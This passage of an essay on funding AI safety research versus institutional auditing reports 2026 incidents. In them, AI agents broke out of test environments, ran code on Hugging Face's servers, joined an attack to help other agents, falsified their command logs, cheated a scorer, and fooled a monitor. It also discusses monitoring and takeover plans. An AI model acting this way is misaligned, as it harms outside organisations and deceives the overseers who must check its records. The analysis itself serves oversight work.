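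Less than three days after the first message on that board, the agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. Their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined to help their "peers". One would expect this if copies share a flaw. The agents also reached several goals that METR thinks even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone, so tests of single agents would have missed part of the danger.

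Isolation failed because the package store did not keep its users apart. The agents also tampered with the evidence overseers would need, developing a way to make their records show a different command from the one they had run. METR found such false entries in about 7% of the records it examined. All the cases it saw were small trials, though it could not rule out subtler ones. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours, but they held back because they thought the scorer would check how they got them. OpenAI had not included such a check, but the agents' belief in it led them to cheat more elaborately.

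Anthropic's incidents began differently, with a misconfiguration. McKerchar reports in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* that Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure and found, among 141,006 test runs, three incidents in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the misconfiguration had connected them to the internet through the test environment of Irregular, an outside evaluation company. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate case that AISI reported on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online after AISI had deliberately given it internet access for a test.

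In September, Anthropic published a closer assessment that added a fourth incident. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* points out that this contradicts Anthropic's July explanation, and reports that the model's reasoning persuaded a monitor.

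McKerchar argued that OpenAI's case was more about poor containment than about an attacker, and that ordinary security practice still decides the outcome. This explains well how the agents got out, but not why they carried on once they had evidence that the targets were real. Although better containment would have prevented these break-ins, the same models could behave just as recklessly in a customer's system, where they need access to do their work.

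The dates show how quickly different people responded.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents are already using unsanctioned message boards during OpenAI's training |
| 26 June | A model first gains administrator access to OpenAI's package store |
| 11 July | Agents run code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| Mid-July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
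| 29 July | OpenAI and METR agree on an independent investigation |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three incidents |
| 26 August | METR publishes its findings about OpenAI |
| 9 September | Anthropic publishes its revised assessment |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

Hugging Face, rather than an auditor or a regulator, cut off the attack on its systems about two days after the agents first ran code there. This was partly luck, since many of the agents' runs had ended on 12 July for reasons METR could not establish. Agents later compromised more of OpenAI's own systems. METR reported its findings six weeks after Hugging Face acted, and California sued 18 weeks after.

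The message boards of May were a warning. An embedded auditor might have found them by reading the training logs in June, but could not have found them by testing only the finished model. Testing was also part of the problem, because the harm in all these cases happened during evaluations. In two of the disclosures, the environment belonged to an outside evaluator, the kind of organisation on which institutional warrant depends.

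The investigation of OpenAI was also limited. Two METR employees and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at the company, and OpenAI decided which dates and questions they could cover. They could not examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. METR believes a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's agreement with METR allows an extendable eight weeks and lets employees share confidential information, which should make it easier to find causes.

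### Speed, visibility, correlation and recovery

The break-ins suggest that the two agendas fail in different ways.

| | Technical trustworthiness | Institutional warrant |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A new model or tool can defeat a safeguard on its first day | Findings lose value over weeks or months, but a badly drawn rule misses a new system from the start |
| Visibility | The failure may stay hidden until someone searches the logs or a victim notices | A late law is obvious, but an outdated certificate looks like a current one |
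| Correlation | All copies of a model share its flaws | All developers that pass the same weak test enjoy the same false confidence |
| Recovery | A developer can replace a model on its own servers quickly, once it has a remedy | New laws take years, but authorities can use existing powers within days |

Technical failures are more sudden than institutional ones, and they do the direct harm. They can also be easier to repair, because one correction reaches every copy the developer runs. But finding the right correction takes longer than applying it. Anthropic, for example, changed its explanation after six weeks. A developer also cannot correct copies that other people have downloaded.

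The worst case is a jump in capability that undermines both agendas at once. In the previous section's model, an unsafe share of 20% and a detection rate of 70% gave a 6% risk of an unsafe release. If a new generation of models raises the unsafe share to 30% and the detection rate stays at 70%, the risk rises to 9%. If the detection rate falls to 40% and the unsafe share stays at 20%, the risk rises to 12%. If both change, the risk rises to 18%, three times the original figure.

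Both failures are likely to happen together when developers and auditors depend on the same tests. A model that recognises tests, for example, could mislead its developer during training and the auditor afterwards. Some institutional tools are less vulnerable. A vendor's promise to pay for every overdose stays in force whatever the tests missed. A rule that keeps agents off the hospital's ordering system works even if an agent has bad aims, as long as the agent cannot get around it.

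### AI as researcher and auditor

Faster AI progress also means more capable AI to help with both agendas. If AI speeds up safety research and auditing as much as everything else, neither agenda has to fall behind.

The gain may be smaller than the increase in labour suggests. Cotra uses a simple model in which research depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, so output grows with the square root of labour. If AI made safety researchers ten times as productive and their computing power stayed the same, they would progress only about 3.2 times as fast. Quadrupling their computing power would double that speed.

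AI may also help capability research more than safety research. Developers can train a model intensively on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics, but many safety questions require judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Some safety work is easy to check, though. An attack on a safeguard either works or fails, which may be why Anthropic's automated search for attacks could match hundreds of human testers.

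Auditors can benefit most from AI when there is too much to read. The three investigators at OpenAI had about 1,300 very long records and six days, so each would have had to read more than 70 records a day. They used about $400,000 worth of free AI access instead. METR admits it had to delegate heavily to AI agents that were often unreliable. Its classifiers, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, missed some falsified records, including those of the agent that had founded the message board. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models in OpenAI's test, so the classifiers might have shared some blind spots with the agents they were checking.

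Even an unreliable AI reader can be much better than sampling by hand. Anthropic's three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, according to TechSpot. An auditor would have to read about 55,000 randomly chosen runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the six. An AI that read every run but had a 50% chance of missing each break-in would have a 98% chance of finding at least one. If it either caught or missed all the runs from the same incident, the chance would still be 88%.

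An auditor should test whether its AI reader really catches half, for example by hiding 100 invented break-ins among the real records and counting how many the reader reports. This would estimate the detection rate, although real agents may hide their actions in ways the auditor has not imagined. If the reader and the agent come from different developers, the two should also be less likely to share the same flaw.

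Speeding up the reading shortens only part of an audit. Suppose reading takes 60% of an eleven-week audit, and interviews, negotiations over access and final judgments take the rest. If AI made the reading ten times as fast, the audit would still take about five weeks.

### Buying time

Institutions can also slow capability growth, or delay the use of a dangerous system until researchers know how to make it safe. Suppose researchers need eight months to adapt a safety method to a new generation of models. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it will have quadrupled by the time they finish. If a shared limit on developers stretched the doubling time to eight months, the horizon would only have doubled.

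Slower progress would help auditors too. If material changes came every four months instead of every two, a quarterly audit would be current 70% of the time, up from 52%, with no extra work by the auditors.

Legislatures are usually too slow to respond to a single model, but authorities with existing powers can act quickly enough. The US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 took two models out of use at once, though people using them harmlessly also lost access. Governments and developers could agree in advance on events that would trigger a pause, such as an agent escaping from a test environment, so they wouldn't have to negotiate during an emergency. Events during OpenAI's training in May and June might have triggered such a pause weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

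A pause, like any other check, has to bind every serious competitor. Progress may not slow much on its own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. The value of a pause also depends on how people use it. The next generation of models may be safer if researchers spend six months finding out why agents joined the July attack, but if developers spend that time preparing a larger training run, auditors will face a bigger jump in capability when the pause ends.

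## Where the next dollar or researcher reduces most risk

A pause reduces risk only if enough people work on safety while it lasts and have enough funding. Both are limited, and the best use of the next dollar or researcher depends partly on which runs out first.

### People and philanthropic money

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. For the 2025 figures, the author listed more than 110 organisations and guessed the number of relevant staff at each from its website, LinkedIn and published work. The technical workforce has grown by about 21% a year.

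Funding has grown faster. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, raised its grants for technical safety from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Rough estimates from public information suggest that the main funders gave about $550 million to AI safety of all kinds in 2025 and may give about $1.8 billion in 2026. Both totals count some money twice, and Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of each. The 2026 estimate is especially uncertain because Coefficient Giving warned in March that its AI grants might not rise dramatically this year. It would rather help found organisations that can use much more money later.

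Early in 2025, Coefficient Giving concluded that technical safety was no longer short of useful research directions and was now limited mainly by funding and talent. Coefficient Giving is also short of people to assess grants. Some of the candidates it wants to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at an AI company.

Institutional work also draws on political money that these totals largely leave out. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes the committees that raise money for US election campaigns. One of them, Leading the Future, set out to discourage AI regulation with more than $100 million but reported no new donations in the quarter before the November elections. By then, committees that favour AI safety had become a major source of campaign money.

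### What AI companies spend

Philanthropic budgets are tiny compared with those of AI companies. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which discusses the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, puts the company's cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Coefficient Giving's technical grants for all of 2025 would come to about 0.1% of that cash.

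Much less is known about how much the companies spend on safety. Anthropic released a snapshot in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work used about 6% of the company's computing power for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) adds Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so the share does not measure total effort. The figure also covers one week at one company, which decided for itself what to count as safety.

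### Why headcounts are a poor guide to neglect

With 600 people on the technical list and 500 on the other, neither agenda looks much more neglected. But the lists don't divide people by whether their work serves technical trustworthiness or institutional warrant. The technical list includes METR (31 people), Apollo Research (19), Transluce (15) and AISI's evaluators (50), whose tests mostly help outsiders judge models. Moving those 115 people to the other list would change the totals to about 485 and 615.

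The non-technical list includes forecasters, campaigners and academics, many of whom do nothing to help a hospital decide whether to rely on a dosing agent. It leaves out the insurers, lawyers, accountants and medical regulators who might. Many more than 500 people may be working on institutional warrant, but far fewer than 500 are able to audit a frontier model.

The technical total is probably too low as well. The list gives Anthropic 40 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, and readers of the analysis questioned the first two figures. One reader noticed that each new edition had raised the estimates for past years, and inferred that the true current total might be 50–100% higher, which would mean between 900 and 1,200 technical staff. The author thought the estimates had risen partly because organisations were added and partly because the method changed.

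A funder needs to know what one more person working on a problem could achieve. That depends on whether the person could get access to models and whether anyone would act on what they found. Even a perfect count of the people working on the problem would not show this.

### Dividing the next $10 million

The earlier model of unsafe releases can turn such judgments into a comparison. In it, risk is *q* × (1 − *s*), where *q* is the unsafe share of candidates and *s* is the detection rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $10 million of technical work lowers *q* by 0.01 and $10 million of institutional work raises *s* by 0.02. The technical work reduces risk by 0.01 × (1 − *s*), and the institutional work reduces it by 0.02 × *q*.

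| Situation | *q* | *s* | Technical work removes | Institutional work removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 points | 0.4 points |
| Checks get worse | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 points | 0.4 points |
| Models get worse | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 points | 1.0 point |
| Both get worse | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |

At the starting point, the money should go to institutions. If checks deteriorate, technical work becomes the better investment, because most unsafe candidates then reach users and preventing one does more good. If models deteriorate instead, improving checks does more good because there are more unsafe candidates to catch. Deterioration in one area can therefore be a reason to fund the other. When both deteriorate, as they might after a jump in capability, the two investments are equally good and each is worth more than at the start.

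The result depends as much on the yields as on *q* and *s*. If $10 million of technical work lowered *q* by 0.02 instead of 0.01, technical work would reduce risk more at the starting point, by 0.6 points against 0.4. Nobody has measured either yield, and a guess could easily be wrong by more than a factor of two. Whatever made *s* fall, such as models recognising tests, might also make it harder to raise again.

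In the model, splitting the money is never the best option if each extra dollar achieves as much as the last. Spending $100 million entirely on checks would cut the risk from 6% to 2%, while spending it all on technical work or splitting it evenly would cut the risk to 3%. But each extra dollar usually achieves less as spending rises. If the second $50 million in either agenda bought only a fifth as much as the first, an even split would leave a risk of 3%, compared with 3.6% for checks alone and 4.2% for technical work alone.

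The ranking can also change when people are scarcer than money. Suppose $10 million pays for either 20 technical researchers or 40 auditors for a year. At the starting point, each researcher removes 0.015 points of risk and each auditor 0.010. A foundation with plenty of applicants and little money should hire auditors. If it had plenty of money but could find only 20 suitable people, each equally able to do either job, it should hire researchers.

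### Whether companies would pay for reliability anyway

Advocates of institutional work often argue that it is neglected. Developers have to make their models reliable to sell them, they say, but have no such reason to pay outsiders to look for faults. On this view, a foundation that funds reliability is paying for work that a company would have done anyway.

Suppose a vendor would have funded 80% of a $10 million reliability project itself, but only 10% of an outside audit programme. At the starting point, the foundation's money would then remove 0.06 points of risk through technical work and 0.36 points through audits.

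But customers pay only for the reliability they can see. A hospital will drop a vendor whose agent gets one dose in 20 wrong, so the vendor has a strong reason to fix that. The same hospital would probably never learn that the agent behaves differently during tests, and a developer that solved this problem would share the benefit with its competitors. Research on hidden aims, evaluation awareness and very rare failures may therefore be as neglected as audits. Mowshowitz's reading of the Anthropic filing suggests the same. On that reading, the company treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering issue, says it will not slow down alone, and expects to lose to its rivals if it does not get AI to improve AI.

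Recent events have weakened the second half of the argument. Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend $2 billion on embedded evaluation, more than all the main philanthropic funders may give to AI safety this year. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the three companies hope to launch their own standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. Companies will evidently pay for scrutiny, but they have much less reason to do so when they cannot influence its scope, secrecy rules and staff. Outside money displaces the least company funding when it supports that kind of scrutiny.

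So neglect gives a funder a reason to avoid whatever sells, in either agenda. It does not favour institutions as such.

### If AI takes over technical research

Another argument for institutions is that if AI will soon do most technical research, people should spend the time before then on work AI cannot do for them, such as passing laws and winning regulators' confidence. If AI makes safety researchers ten times as productive within two years, a year of research today would accomplish about as much as five weeks of research then.

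Automation is moving quickly. According to IT之家, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, although it did none of the measured work entirely by itself. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had a Claude model judge how far AI had automated each kind of task. A model may be a poor judge of its own contribution, but only a very large error could explain the whole rise.

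Most of that work was not safety research, and some safety research is the kind of work AI does badly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

The argument also assumes that people will be able to trust the automated researchers. An AI with bad aims could do alignment research that looked sound but wasn't, and people would have to notice. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* makes a related criticism of Google's April 2025 safety plan, which relies on AI to help align later AI. The post lists eight conditions that all have to hold, such as Google spending enough of its computing power on alignment. If each had a 90% chance of holding, independently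 of the others, the plan would have a 43% chance of working. Some conditions can be met in more than one way, which helps, and if one holds, the others may be more likely to. But people have to do the technical work of making the first automated researchers trustworthy before relying on them.

Human attention may then become the limit. Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week and passes the 50 or so most urgent, about one in 2,000, to people. If automated safety research grew at a similar rate, researchers who could tell good work from bad would become more valuable.

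The automation argument holds up only as a guide to which technical work to do first. As automation approaches, research that makes AI helpers trustworthy or their output easy to check becomes more valuable, and research that an AI could soon repeat in an afternoon becomes less so.

### Lead times

Institutions also take longer to build than most research projects. Illinois passed its audit law in July 2026, and the first audits are due in 2028. A law that comes after the system it was meant to stop does little for the people that system harms, which suggests that work on institutions should start early if it is done at all.

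The risk added by delay depends on how soon a dangerous system might appear. Suppose that, until it appears, the system is equally likely to do so in any month, and that it takes *m* years on average. If an institution will be ready in *t* years, the chance that the system has not appeared by then is e^(−*t*/*m*).

| Institution is ready in | Danger comes in 2 years on average | Danger comes in 5 years on average |
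|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 88% | 95% |
| 1 year | 61% | 82% |
| 3 years | 22% | 55% |

If the danger is two years away on average, a law that takes three years would have to prevent about four times as much harm as a voluntary arrangement that takes three months to set up to be equally worth funding. Some laws could meet that standard, since a voluntary arrangement binds only the companies that accept it. The table also understates the value of late laws, because a law that comes too late for the first dangerous system may still prevent harm from the next, unless the first does irreversible damage.

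Some institutions can act quickly. METR had employee-like access to Anthropic about a month after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators. A funder who expects danger soon can pay for evaluators, incident reporting and advance agreements on when to pause, and leave long legislative campaigns to funders who expect more time.

The philosopher Toby Ord set out a more general way to think about this in a 2014 essay on the timing of work to reduce existential risk. People working close to a danger know more about it, so they misdirect less of their effort. Early work is better for changing a field's direction before it becomes fixed, building skills and attracting more people. It also suits problems in which each step depends on the one before, because adding people at the end cannot make up for a late start.

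Ord's distinctions apply within both agendas, since each includes some work that is best done early and some that can wait. Decisions about who pays auditors and who may choose them belong early, because they will be hard to change once an industry has grown up around them. The detailed test for a particular model is best written once the model exists. On the technical side, developing an interpretability method may take several rounds of discovery that must happen in sequence, which is a reason to start early, whereas patching a known weakness can wait.

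The clearest case for acting early is that small programmes can grow. In 2019, Coefficient Giving granted $250,000 to a student-run summer programme whose first group had five fellows. It became MATS, which trains AI safety researchers and now runs several groups a year of around 100 people. MATS says that more than 80% of its former fellows work full-time in the field. Some of them would have entered it anyway, and Coefficient Giving chose to write about one of its best results. But auditing has no training programme with a comparable record, and the shortage of people who can audit a frontier model will last until somebody starts one.

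### When there is nothing safe to approve

Sceptics of institutional work argue that it is irrelevant if nobody can build a trustworthy model, because no institution can give good grounds for relying on something that does not exist. They are right about what would justify reliance, but their argument can mislead funders deciding where to spend money.

In the extreme case, every candidate is unsafe and *q* is 1. With *s* at 0.7, lowering *q* by 0.01 would then remove 0.3 points of risk, while raising *s* by 0.02 would remove 2 points. A certifier that rejects every dosing agent leaves the hospital with no agent to rely on, but it keeps unsafe ones away from patients. Institutions prevent the most harm when technical work has failed, provided that the checks can recognise an unsafe system and somebody has the power to stop it.

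Even if no test can tell safe systems from dangerous ones, a government can prohibit a whole class of systems, such as everything trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Society would then lose whatever good those systems would have done. Only technical work can avoid that loss, so the sceptics' argument is strongest for people who want the benefits of AI as well as protection from its harms.

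The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) followed much the same reasoning. It worked on technical alignment from its early years, but in January 2024 it announced that it thought such research very unlikely to succeed in time, and that it would turn mainly to policy and informing the public. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts its technical programme as closed in 2024. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI have since compared four scenarios for governing advanced AI. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* discusses the one they prefer, "Off Switch and Halt", in which governments acquire the ability to stop dangerous AI development and then use it.

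MIRI's choice makes sense if technical work does almost nothing to reduce risk. Recent models give some reason to doubt that, since training made Mythos 5.2 leave its test sandbox far less often than Mythos 5 did. MIRI would answer that it worries about systems much more capable than people, and that good behaviour in a sandbox is poor evidence of how those systems would behave. Even if that is right, a halt would have to end at some point, and somebody would need to have done the technical work by then.

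### Plans for different amounts of political will

Much of this disagreement is about what governments and companies will be willing to do. Greenblatt (2025) organises *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* around that question, with plans that differ in how much time somebody secures for safety work before AI becomes too powerful to control.

| Plan | Who secures the time | How much time |
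|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading AI company, by using up its lead | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with little support and limited computing power | Almost none |
| E | Practically nobody | None |

Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are personal judgments, but they imply that more political will would greatly reduce risk. A campaign that shifted one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would reduce risk by 0.68 percentage points, more than either $10 million purchase does at the invented starting point.

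Greenblatt nevertheless recommends putting most effort into Plans C and D, after weighing both how likely and how dangerous each situation is. That means working with or inside AI companies, whose staff and leaders would have to carry out those plans. Under Plan E, the priority would instead be to create some political will. The recommendation depends on how hard it is to influence governments. Someone who thought a campaign could shift five percentage points of probability for the price of a modest research programme would reasonably choose the campaign.

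In later work, Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen say they think an AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even under Plan C. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises their advice for a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months. By default, the company would keep making its models more capable until they could automate both AI research and safety research. It would then stop, spend most of its lead making them trustworthy, and hand the remaining work over to them. They also advise using AI labour to buy more time, for instance by developing technology for verifying international agreements, so part of this technical plan is institutional.

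Both also helped to write AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which recommends a version of Plan A in which the US and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with their co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the initial cost of verification hardware at less than $10 billion, plus perhaps 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre. Philanthropists could not easily pay that, but the two governments could. Agreement between the governments is harder to get than the money, and funding can promote it only indirectly.

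It can be reasonable to recommend Plan A while putting most effort into Plans C and D, because the plan with the best outcome may not be the one where one more researcher helps most.

### Portfolios

Holden Karnofsky doubts that anyone needs a single plan. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* (2023) describes four kinds of work, each of which improves the odds whether or not the others succeed:

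- alignment research
- standards and monitoring
- AI projects that are both successful and careful
- information security, which keeps dangerous models from being stolen

Karnofsky thought that people worried about existential risk were giving too little attention to standards and security. His advice on standards is now less compelling because more people work in governance and companies have begun to pay for evaluation. The case for a playbook remains more convincing, since a funder doesn't need to know in advance which situation will arise. But a playbook gives little help in deciding how to spend the next $10 million, because all four kinds of work can be worthwhile even when one of them reduces much more risk per dollar than the rest.

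Kapoor and colleagues want a broader set of defences than either agenda supplies, with alignment as only one of them, and they call society's resilience the most neglected. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so some harmful uses will get past both developers and checkers. They also want existing institutions to change instead of merely holding AI back. In medicine, for example, they would ask how regulators could speed up drug testing so that patients benefit from drugs that AI helps discover.

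Resilience lowers *L*, the harm that an unsafe system does after release. At the starting point, a programme that reduced *L* by 10% would do as much good as removing 0.6 points of risk, more than either purchase in the first row of the table. For the dosing agent, such a programme might train pharmacists to query unusual orders and keep antidotes on the ward. These measures work whether or not anyone has found the flaw. They do less against a catastrophe from which nobody recovers, the case that worries MIRI and Greenblatt most. Kapoor and colleagues announced their views along with a new research organisation devoted to them, so they have a stake in calling resilience "neglected". They also give no estimate of what it costs.

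### A funder, a researcher and a government

Faced with the same evidence, different people can reasonably choose differently, because they control different things.

A foundation can fund work that companies will not, and its best options are probably evaluators who take no money from developers, training for auditors, and technical research that no customer would notice. It may first have to help create some of the organisations it funds. Coefficient Giving reports that many of its best grants became possible only after it had recruited a founder or helped set up the organisation, and that this work takes far more staff time per dollar at the beginning. A foundation with two employees might therefore do better to support existing groups. A foundation could also spend a little on measuring what its grants achieve, for example by paying researchers to plant flaws in models and count how many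 each auditor finds before and after a grant.

A researcher's ability can matter more than everything in the table. At the invented starting point, an average technical researcher removes 0.015 points of risk a year and an average auditor 0.010. Someone twice as good as average at interpretability and half as good at auditing would remove 0.030 points a year in interpretability and 0.005 in auditing. Someone with the opposite talents would remove 0.0075 and 0.020. It also matters who would take the job otherwise. A well-paid post at a frontier developer attracts many strong candidates, so accepting it may add only the difference between the first choice and the second. If an outside evaluator can't fill its vacancies, taking a job there adds the researcher's whole contribution. But under Greenblatt's Plan D, a few people inside a company might decide how it uses its most dangerous models,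 and nobody outside could take their place.

Only a government can require access for auditors, make developers carry insurance, protect whistleblowers and stop a release. It should therefore usually put these measures before research grants, even if its officials think that technical work matters more. It will need some technical staff to use these powers well, and may have to pay them more than the civil service normally allows. A smaller country without a frontier developer has little influence over how companies train their models, but it can decide what its hospitals may buy, share the cost of testing with its neighbours, and prepare its emergency services for the failures that testing misses.
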